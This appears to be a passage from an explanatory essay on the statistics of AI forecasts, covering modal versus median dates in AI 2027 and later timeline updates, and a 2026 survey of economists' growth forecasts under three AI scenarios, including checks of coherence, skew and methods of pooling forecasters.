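These gaps measure skew poorly. If the team had found time to move the story to 2028, the gap between the scenario's date and Kokotajlo's median would have disappeared without any change in his beliefs about AI.

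### Four numbers that people call "the forecast"

Readers of the group's work can find at least four different dates for the same milestone.

| Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modal year | The year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive | 2027 for AGI, at publication |
| Median date | The date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived | 2028 for AGI (Kokotajlo, at publication) |
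| Median-parameter run | The model's output when every input is at its median | June 2028 for automated coding (Kokotajlo's inputs, April 2026) |
| All-things-considered view | What the forecaster believes after adjusting the model's output | A median of 2030 for a superhuman coder (Lifland, at publication) |

The all-things-considered view is a distribution with its own mode and median, and it can differ a lot from the model's. When the group published AI 2027, its model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something.

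An adjustment can also change the shape of a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Halstead's inputs, the model produced a 70% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability that it arrives after January 2035.

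The median date often differs from the date given by the median-parameter run when several inputs are uncertain. To find the median date, the group runs its model many times, drawing each input at random from a range, and takes the middle of the resulting dates. The median-parameter run is a single run with every input set to the middle of its range. The two dates match if only one input is uncertain and a higher value always means a later date.

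Suppose, using invented numbers, that shortages of chips, data and electricity each have an independent 40% chance of delaying AGI by two years, and otherwise cause no delay. The median delay from each is zero, so a run that sets every parameter to its median has no delay. But the chance of avoiding all three delays is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance of at most one delay is about 65%, so the median total delay is two years.

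A median-parameter run is more useful for finding out which inputs matter, as in a comparison the AI Futures Project made in April 2026. Two of the inputs concern the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the Automated Coder arrived in June 2028. Replacing his four-month doubling time for the time horizon with Lifland's 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. Kokotajlo thought the milestone required a time horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it required 125 years, and also adopting Lifland's requirement moved the date to December 2029. The two requirements are about seven doublings apart, which would take more than two and a half years at a constant 4.5 months each, but the date moved by only 14 months because the doublings get faster in the model.

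### An old mode and a new median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, reported that improvements since April had moved its median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. Several newspapers covered the change, and the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

The group objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's median-parameter run. The Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median. All four mistook the date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

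Treating 2027 as the median forecast, rather than the most likely year, overstates how far the forecasts later moved, by an amount that depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about 2.5 years between April 2025 and January 2026, but the change looks like 3.5 years when measured from 2027. Lifland's median moved by 3.5 years, which looks like 7.5 when measured from 2027. These figures assume that a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as in the group's own graph.

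The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The group admits that the comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It wrote to each publication, and the only one to reply denied any error in its article, according to a comment below *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### Why a chain of most likely steps ends too early

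Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. Writing a scenario chronologically can make its events unfold too quickly, even if the author judges each step correctly.

Suppose AGI requires three steps, one after another. The time each step takes, in years, follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, a lopsided curve that statisticians often use for waiting times. Its density is

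f(t) = t × e^(−t)

The slope of this curve, (1 − t) × e^(−t), is zero at t = 1, so the most likely duration is one year. But the step has a 74% chance of taking longer. The median duration is about 1.7 years and the mean is two.

An author who gives every step its most likely duration will have AGI arrive after three years. If the steps are independent, their total follows a gamma distribution with shape 6, because the shapes add when the scales are equal. The density of the total is

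g(t) = t⁵ × e^(−t) / 120

The curve peaks at five years, since its slope is proportional to t⁴ × (5 − t) × e^(−t). The median is about 5.7 years and the mean is six. The chance of finishing within three years is only 8%.

Adding the most likely duration of each step generally doesn't give the most likely total, although adding the means always gives the mean total. To finish in three years, all three steps must avoid the long delays that each is prone to, and an unusually fast step can't save much time because no step can take less than zero. The error grows with the number of steps. For n steps of this kind, adding the modes gives n years, while the true mode is 2n − 1 years, so the estimate for ten steps is ten years instead of 19. If the durations followed symmetric bell curves instead, adding the modes would give the right total.

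The result also depends on the lengths of the three steps being independent. But a shortage of computing power might slow every step, and a better training method might speed them all up. In the extreme case, all three steps take the same amount of time, whatever that is.

| Years until AGI | Independent steps | Steps of equal duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the steps' modes | 3 | 3 |
| Mode of the total | 5 | 3 |
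| Sum of the steps' medians | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median of the total | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Mean of the total | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of finishing within 3 years | 8% | 26% |

When the steps move together, three years is the most likely total. But that is two years before the median, and AGI has only about a one in four chance of arriving by then. The table also shows another median-parameter run. Adding the steps' medians gives 5.0 years whether or not the steps are independent, but this matches the true median only when they move together.

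The scenario is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median in 2024, not because of this arithmetic. The team forecast the spacing of the milestones separately. The arithmetic does show why anyone who writes a scenario step by step should compare the end date with a forecast of the whole, as the group did.

### The most likely story can be an untypical one

Events have the same problem as durations. In the AXRP interview, Lifland imagines that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include it. But AI 2027 covers 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027, and the chance of the event happening at least once in that time is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%.

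With ten independent kinds of extraordinary event, each with the same 3% chance per month, about ten events would happen on average over that period. The chance of none would be about one in 23,000. Yet the story with none is still more likely than any other single story, because adding one particular event in one particular month divides the probability by about 32. Stories with eight, ten or 12 surprises are each less likely, but there are so many of them that together they have far more probability.

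AI 2027 was written with this problem in mind and tries to avoid a story that is too normal. Lifland thinks it probably doesn't go far enough. He also points out that if a scenario includes more surprises, critics can single out any one of them as implausible and will usually be right.

The most likely outcome also depends on how the author groups the outcomes, as when the forecaster in the first section split moderate AI into two variants. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an advanced AI shares its developers' goals, and a 70% chance that it has one of seven other goals, each equally likely. If the author asks only whether the AI shares its developers' goals, the most likely answer is no, but if the author lists all eight possibilities separately, shared goals are the most likely, at 30% against 10% for each of the others.

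The authors tried to choose the most likely answers to the largest questions, including whether the AIs would be misaligned and whether the government would get involved. They then added details that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AIs' specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Settling the largest questions first avoids the trap in the example, but it means that "most likely" applies only to the outline of AI 2027 and not to its details.

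Even a modal year depends on how the forecaster groups dates. A forecaster might give AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. The modal year is then 2027. If the same forecaster reports two-year periods, 2026–27 has a 23% chance and 2028–29 has a 29% chance, so the most likely period no longer includes 2027.

### Dates without a mean

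The mean–mode gap, the Bank of England's measure of skew, usually cannot be used for arrival dates. If there is any probability q that the event never happens, the mean waiting time is

E(T) = (1 − q) × (mean time if it happens) + q × ∞ = ∞

This is true even if q is one in a million. An analyst can get a finite mean by assuming the event happens by some cut-off, such as 2100, but the result then depends on the cut-off and ignores the possibility that worried the forecaster.

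Percentiles can still be calculated as long as enough of the probability falls on actual dates. In the following table, the left column shows the three independent steps from above, and the right column adds a 20% chance that AGI never arrives.

| Years until AGI | Certain to arrive | 20% chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, if it arrives | 5 | 5 |
| 25th percentile | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Median | 5.7 | 6.5 |
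| 75th percentile | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 90th percentile | 9.3 | None |
| Mean | 6 | Infinite |

The right column has no 90th percentile because AGI has only an 80% chance of ever arriving in that forecast. The first section's formula for quantile skewness therefore can't be used for that column, but the version that uses the 25th and 75th percentiles gives +0.09 for the left column and +0.32 for the right. The modal date is the same in both, so a reader who knew only that date could not tell that one forecaster sees a 20% chance that AGI never arrives.

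A planner who needs a mean can ask about a quantity other than AGI's arrival date. Tax revenue in 2035, for example, has an ordinary average that includes futures where AGI hasn't arrived.

Forecasters can also shorten the late tail by their choice of question. Since August 2026 the group's dates have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group's earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, while some of the group explicitly assumed there would be none. The new definition is clearer, but it excludes many futures in which AGI comes late, and it makes comparisons with the earlier dates less exact.

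### Is a modal year a fair choice?

Some readers thought choosing the modal year was misleading. They argued that medians of 2028 and 2031 at publication made 2029 or 2030 the natural setting for the story. They also expected the public to treat the year in the title as a prediction and to dismiss the authors if 2027 passed without superintelligence.

Lifland replied that using the mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's distribution and the forecaster is open about it. He added that AI 2027 was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee. He said the other authors found 2027 plausible enough to take part. He has since said it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

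The percentile test is sensible because it rules out a mode in the far tail, which is a real danger with arrival dates. If someone thinks AGI has a constant 15% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, their most likely year will always be next year, even though their median is in the fifth year. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, very probably passed the test. It's less clear that Lifland did, with a median four years after the scenario's date.

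AI 2027 did less well on openness. It disclosed the later median at publication, but the explanation near the top of the page came more than seven months later, after many people had read the scenario.

A scenario set in an early year can still be useful as a warning. A government might want to know what superintelligence in 2027 would look like even if it thought the probability was well below one half. But this only partly justifies the choice of year, because AI 2027 gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A better justification is the one the Bank of England's economists gave for publishing a mode, that a definite path gives people something to compare with events.

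### Grading the scenario against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions with what happened. For each quantitative prediction they calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

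The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, they got between 58% and 66%. When they treated every prediction separately, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and method.

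A review of AI 2027 found the early 2026 part of the story, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 part was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies' security was weaker than in the story. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey chosen to measure it. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind seemed roughly right.

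Kokotajlo's own forecast implied a pace below 100%. From April 2025, the middle of 2027 was 2.25 years away and his median, the middle of 2028, was 3.25 years away. Assuming steady progress, his median corresponds to a pace of roughly 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. Lifland's median of 2031 corresponds to about 36%. The grades of 65–90% therefore show that the scenario was somewhat too fast, but they support Kokotajlo's median and suggest that Lifland's was too late.

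The group converts pace into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 places the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Before accounting for AI's own contribution to research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further.

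### The forecasts in late 2026

By the spring, the group had started to move its dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

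A much larger change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

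The update's unanimous forecast is now that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A year with more than half the probability must be both the mode and the median. 2027 is therefore again both the median and the mode for the superhuman AI researcher. For TED-AI, the answer differs between authors. Any author near 35% has a median of 2028 or later, whatever year they consider most likely.

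Most of the update's simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group got an earlier date, February 2027, from its full model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 speed-up. Under 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's version had a speed-up that large, so this date depends on a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed a test. The group investigated why the model failed but reached no firm conclusion.

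Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the group changed its forecast too much. Tadepalli says METR's report, which is about the automation of AI research, provides no evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People who expect a long wait between the two often think a shortage of data from outside AI research will slow the later step. In terms of the gamma example, they think the steps are closer to independent, so fast progress on one is only weak evidence of fast progress on the next. In the group's model, both milestones come from the same research process, so faster progress towards one also brings the other closer.

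The AI researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both agreed that the difference was not huge. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These milestones differ, but the example shows how a moderate disagreement about the next few years can look extreme when a reader sees only one date from each person.

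The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but some AI companies have begun to consider one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models a rule under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. The median delay is about two months for the superhuman AI researcher and about 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI. A forecast of when these systems will arrive would have to include the probability of such a rule, and of much longer pauses. Since these policies mostly delay AI, including them would lengthen the right tail and could move the median later, even if 2027 remained the most likely year.

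## A 2026 survey of economists: scenario probabilities beside overall forecasts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others about three AI scenarios, whereas AI 2027 had followed a single path. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, forecast US economic growth in each, and gave an overall forecast that took every scenario into account. Readers can therefore check whether the scenario forecasts are consistent with the overall forecast, and how much the skew of a group forecast depends on the method used to combine its members' answers.

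### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. Removing those who didn't meet the team's criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research). The team also surveyed 38 superforecasters, who have a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. It had invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but the final sample includes only two of them.

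The economists who responded were less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This didn't change the overall growth forecasts, but it lowered the median growth forecast for 2045–49 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

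These weights can't correct for differences in belief unrelated to age or continent. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part wonders whether the only AI company employees willing to spend the time were those who saw the least impact from AI. Before removing duplicates, the team had 2,209 people in the AI industry on its lists, and 30 of them completed the survey.

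### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not people have adopted it. AI counts as able to do something only if a system can do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance software jobs that would take up to five days, drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would accept, and drives a taxi anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, it can surpass the best human minds and workers. It does years of research in months or days and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the chores and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

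Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030, each choosing the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice.

| Group (average probability) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
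| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The panel has to pick one of the three scenarios, so they exclude each other and cover every outcome, and their probabilities can serve as the weights of a mixture. The probabilities don't quite match the growth forecasts, though, because they are about the panel's vote, while the growth forecasts assume the scenario itself. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks experts will be slow to call it that would give the rapid scenario a low probability.

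The team also showed respondents the results of an earlier survey, in which experts had on average expected 29.8% of such a panel to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' average was within a point of the displayed figure for moderate progress but eight points below it for rapid progress. These answers don't show how much seeing the earlier results influenced the economists.

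The economists' answers varied widely around the averages. A quarter gave slow progress a probability of 16.8% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. All the answers predate the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, which moved its dates much earlier.

### Do the scenarios add up to the overall forecast?

For each scenario, respondents forecast the average annual growth of real gross domestic product (GDP) over two five-year periods, 2025–29 and 2045–49. The team asked for medians so that respondents did not have to guess what a "best prediction" meant. The weighted averages in the following table weight each group's median for a scenario by the group's average probability for that scenario.

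| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.47% | 2.5% |
| Economists, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.59% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–29 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.56% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–49 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.60% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–29 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.85% | 2.5% |
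| AI experts, 2045–49 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.68% | 3.0% |

The economists' figures match to within a tenth of a point. They expected even rapid AI progress to add only about a point to growth, which explains how they could give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast growth of only 2.5%, close to the 2.4% of the previous five years. Many readers found this combination surprising. The economists wrote that new technologies take decades to spread through an economy, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars would hold growth back. Their overall forecast for 2025–29 was nevertheless higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, about what the economists expected if AI progress was slow.

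The AI experts' figures differ by 0.35 percentage points for the first period and 0.68 for the second. These gaps could reflect incoherent beliefs, but they could also come from the small sample or the use of medians. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' overall median in 2045–49 runs from 2.5% to 4.5%, which includes 3.68%. Medians also don't have to add up, even if each expert's forecasts are consistent.

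### Why means add up and medians need not

Means must add up. If Y is the growth rate,

E(Y) = P(slow) × E(Y if slow) + P(moderate) × E(Y if moderate) + P(rapid) × E(Y if rapid)

If 386 of 1,000 possible futures are slow, 474 moderate and 140 rapid, adding up growth across all 1,000 gives the same total, and so the same average, as adding it up scenario by scenario. A forecaster whose means break this rule has contradicted themselves.

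The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. In the first section's worked example, the weighted average of the three growth rates is 3.7%, but the overall median is 3%. A respondent with those beliefs would seem to have made an error of 0.7 points, even though the beliefs are consistent. An upward skew is one possible reason that the AI experts' weighted average is above their overall median.

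The overall median still can't be lower than the lowest scenario median or higher than the highest. For any growth rate below all three scenario medians, the chance of growth at or below that rate is less than 50% in every scenario. It is therefore less than 50% overall, so the overall median must be higher than that rate.

The published figures are also medians across people, which complicates the comparison. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Two of them give rapid progress a 5% chance and expect it to bring 3% growth, so their overall means are 2.05%. The third gives it a 50% chance and expects 10% growth, for an overall mean of 6%. An analyst who has only the group's summary figures sees an average probability of 20% and median growth of 2% and 3%, which combine to 2.2%. That is close to the median overall forecast of 2.05%, so the survey appears to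 pass the test, even though the average of the three overall forecasts is 3.37%. The close match in the economists' row therefore shows that typical answers are consistent with each other, but a minority could still have much higher expectations.

### The authors' own checks

Karger and colleagues tested each respondent's answers separately. They emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd and invited them to correct them, but did not contact members of the public.

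One of their checks used the weighted average, treating each median as a mean. It flagged a respondent only if the weighted average differed from the overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. For someone with an overall forecast of 2.5%, the weighted average would have to be above 15% or below −10%. A test this lenient catches little besides typing errors, which is reasonable because the weighted average of the scenario medians need not equal the overall median.

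Other checks flagged growth forecasts outside a range of −2% to 30%, or tested whether growth rose or fell steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one. The authors excluded a forecast only if its overall median fell outside the range of the three scenario medians, the one pattern that is logically impossible. For growth in 2025–29, this left 66 of the 69 economists, but only 295 of the 401 members of the public.

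Correcting and excluding answers changed the results slightly, usually lowering the growth forecasts. The economists' median for 2025–29 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for 2045–49 fell from 4.5% to 4.0%.

### Which way the forecasts lean

Moderate progress is the economists' most likely scenario, so its growth rate can be used as the mode. For 2045–49, the probability-weighted average of the scenarios' growth rates is 2.59%, which is 0.21 points below the moderate scenario's 2.8%. The slow scenario has a 38.6% probability and growth 0.8 points below the moderate rate, which lowers the average by 0.31 points, while the rapid scenario has a 14.0% probability and growth 0.7 points above it, which raises the average by 0.10. By the Bank of England's measure, the risks to growth in the economists' forecasts are therefore on the downside.

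The superforecasters have almost the same weighted average, 2.60%. But they consider slow progress slightly more likely than moderate progress (45.0% versus 42.4%), so their mode is 2.2% and their mean–mode gap is +0.40. The two groups' skews therefore have opposite signs. Moving 1.4 points of the superforecasters' probability from slow to moderate progress would make moderate the most likely scenario and reduce their gap to zero.

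The economists' gap is also fragile because it uses medians where the formula requires means. The gap would become positive if their mean forecast under rapid progress were above about 5.0%. The mean would reach that level if only one economist in 11 expected 20% growth and the rest averaged 3.5%.

Quantile skewness avoids both problems because it needs neither a mode nor a mean. The survey asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth under rapid progress. The median answers for 2045–49 were as follows.

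| Group | 10th | 50th | 90th | Quantile skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% | +0.17 |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 0 |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% | +0.14 |

The economists' and superforecasters' rows differ only in the median, by half a point, which is too small a difference to show that economists see a longer upper tail. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median runs from 2.8% to 5.0%. With the outer percentiles held fixed, the low end of that interval gives a skewness of +0.40 and the high end gives −0.33. The economists' interval of 3.0% to 4.0% gives a skewness between +0.33 and zero. These samples are too small to establish that any of the three groups has a skewed forecast, or that the groups differ.

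The percentiles also leave out the most extreme outcomes on both sides. Respondents were told to enter −100% for the relevant percentile if they thought human economic activity might cease. One economist raised the possibility that rapid progress could destroy most of human civilisation. But someone who gives that outcome a 3% chance has no reason to change a 10th percentile of 1%, even though it lowers their mean from 3.5% to about 0.4%.

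### Three ways to combine forecasters

A group's percentiles are not any one person's forecast. Karger and colleagues used two methods to produce them, and a third is common elsewhere.

The survey's main results use separate weighted medians for respondents' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so the three numbers usually come from three different people.

The survey's analysis of disagreement used a linear pool, which is a weighted sum of the curves fitted to each respondent's percentiles. For the rapid scenario, respondents who thought it more likely also received more weight.

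Quantile averaging, the remaining method, takes the mean of the members' 10th percentiles, the mean of their 50th percentiles, and so on.

Suppose two forecasters both use bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. One expects growth of 2% and the other 8%.

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 1 point |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 1.2% to 8.8% | 3.7% to 6.3% |
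| Peaks | 2% and 8% | 5% |
| Chance of growth above 8% | 25% | 0.1% |

Both methods always preserve the average of the members' means, but they otherwise produce different forecasts. The linear pool has two peaks and makes growth near 5% very unlikely, as both members do. Quantile averaging produces a single peak at 5% with the same spread as each member's forecast, although 5% is three standard deviations from each member's mean. With only two members, the median of each percentile is halfway between their values, so taking the median gives the same result as quantile averaging.

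The medians behave differently once a third forecaster joins who also expects 2%.

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Median of each percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 3 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 1.0% to 8.5% | 2.7% to 5.3% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| Chance of growth above 7% | 28% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| Quantile skewness | +0.55 | 0 | 0 |

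The forecaster who expects 8% no longer affects the medians, and raising that forecast to 80% would not change them. The linear pool is now strongly skewed upward, although all three members gave symmetric forecasts. The skew comes from differences within the group, because a minority expects far more growth than the majority.

Group medians can also hide a skew that is present in every member's forecast. Suppose three people give 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 1, 2 and 6; 1, 4 and 7.5; and 3.5, 5 and 7. Each forecast is skewed upward, with quantile skewness of +0.60, +0.08 and +0.14. The group medians for the three percentiles are 1, 4 and 7, which match the superforecasters' figures in the earlier table and have no skew.

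Pooling also adds skew in the real data, on a smaller scale. For growth in 2025–29 under rapid progress, the economists' median percentiles are 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%, with a quantile skewness of +0.02. Their linear pool has percentiles of 1.21%, 3.38% and 6.42%, with a skewness of +0.17. All the extra skew comes from differences between economists, because the authors fitted a symmetric normal curve to each economist's growth forecast, which removed any skew in it.

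The best method depends on why forecasters disagree. If they have similar information and report it with some error, a method that averages out the errors will be more accurate. A linear pool adds the differences between forecasters to each forecaster's own uncertainty, so it tends to be too wide. Karger and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated. They prefer medians for their main results partly because of a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues on whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. Unlike medians, however, averages of quantiles still respond to an extreme forecaster.

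If people disagree because they have different theories of what AI will do, the middle of their forecasts may be an outcome that few of them expect. Something similar may be true of the economists. Of the 66 whose forecasts remained, 16 expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–29 if progress was rapid. Those 16 also expected lower labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, with a median of 46.6% compared with 58% for the others. They seem to expect rapid AI progress to have different effects, and the median growth forecast of 3.3% reflects the majority's view.

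### Capping extreme answers

The linear pool would normally keep the minority's upper tail, but the authors capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the pooled variance. The cap mattered most for the AI experts, whose pooled 90th percentile reached it in the rapid-progress scenario.

In a parallel survey, the blogger Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected overall growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th of 85%. A 10% cap would reduce nearly all of that forecast to exactly 10%. If one of the 35 superforecasters in the main results had given 32%, cutting it to 10% would lower the group's mean by 0.63 percentage points. The median would not change, because the capped answer would still be in the upper half of the group.

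There is still a good case for trimming, because some extreme answers are mistakes and reweighting can amplify them. The economist with the largest weight accounted for 6% of the group's total weight, so if that person had typed 35% instead of 3.5%, the group's mean would have risen by almost two percentage points. The survey's range check would have caught that error, but it would also have flagged a sincere forecast of 32%.

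Other extreme answers are sincere but not meant as measurements. One economist entered 20% growth for a best case of "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, reports that some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant indicator, asking, for instance, whether it would include economic activity in outer space. The mean is hard to interpret when it depends on how a handful of people answered such a question.

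The median is a sensible choice for a typical forecast of growth but a poor one for measuring skew, because the trimmed answers are the evidence of skew. The paper reduces this problem by printing the share of probability above 10% beside each pooled curve. Readers can therefore see how much probability lies beyond the cap, but not how far beyond it extends, which they would need to know to calculate the mean.

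### What do the forecasters disagree about?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that disagreements about AI and growth are mostly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled growth forecast into four parts.

| Source of variance | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
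| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individuals' stated uncertainty about their own forecasts. Nearly all the variance from disagreement is about what happens to growth in a given scenario, and the authors conclude that Cunningham was wrong. The pattern is even stronger for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about scenarios for 0.2%.

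The table is easy to misread. A thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But the paper's figure for all variance between scenarios is 5.1%, and almost all of that is each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The method can produce the opposite answer. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 8%. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2.4% to 6%. Here 89% of the variance is between scenarios, and disagreement about capabilities contributes 11%, compared with 3% for disagreement about growth within scenarios.

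But the 0.3% does not mean that economists agree about AI. It follows from the authors' formulas that

variance from disagreement about scenarios = (variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress) × (gap in mean growth between scenarios)²

The gap is a group-level figure, and the paper's numbers imply that it is about one percentage point for 2025–29. If one economist were certain of rapid progress and another were certain it wouldn't happen, their disagreement would still change expected growth by only about one point by this measure. The result therefore depends on the group's view that rapid progress does little for growth. The same differences in probability would matter far more among people who thought it would add 20 points.

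In a parallel survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was again 2.5%. If growth is one percentage point higher under rapid progress, an extra ten points of probability should raise expected growth by only 0.1 points, which is too little to notice when many people round to the nearest half point.

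The choice of categories also matters. The authors did not ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles under slow or moderate progress, so they combined the two scenarios into one. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate, where the economists differed most, therefore counts as disagreement about growth within a scenario. A rough calculation from the quartiles suggests that this accounts for one or two per cent of the total variance in 2025–29. That is several times the 0.3% but far below 16.1%, so it doesn't overturn the authors' conclusion for that period.

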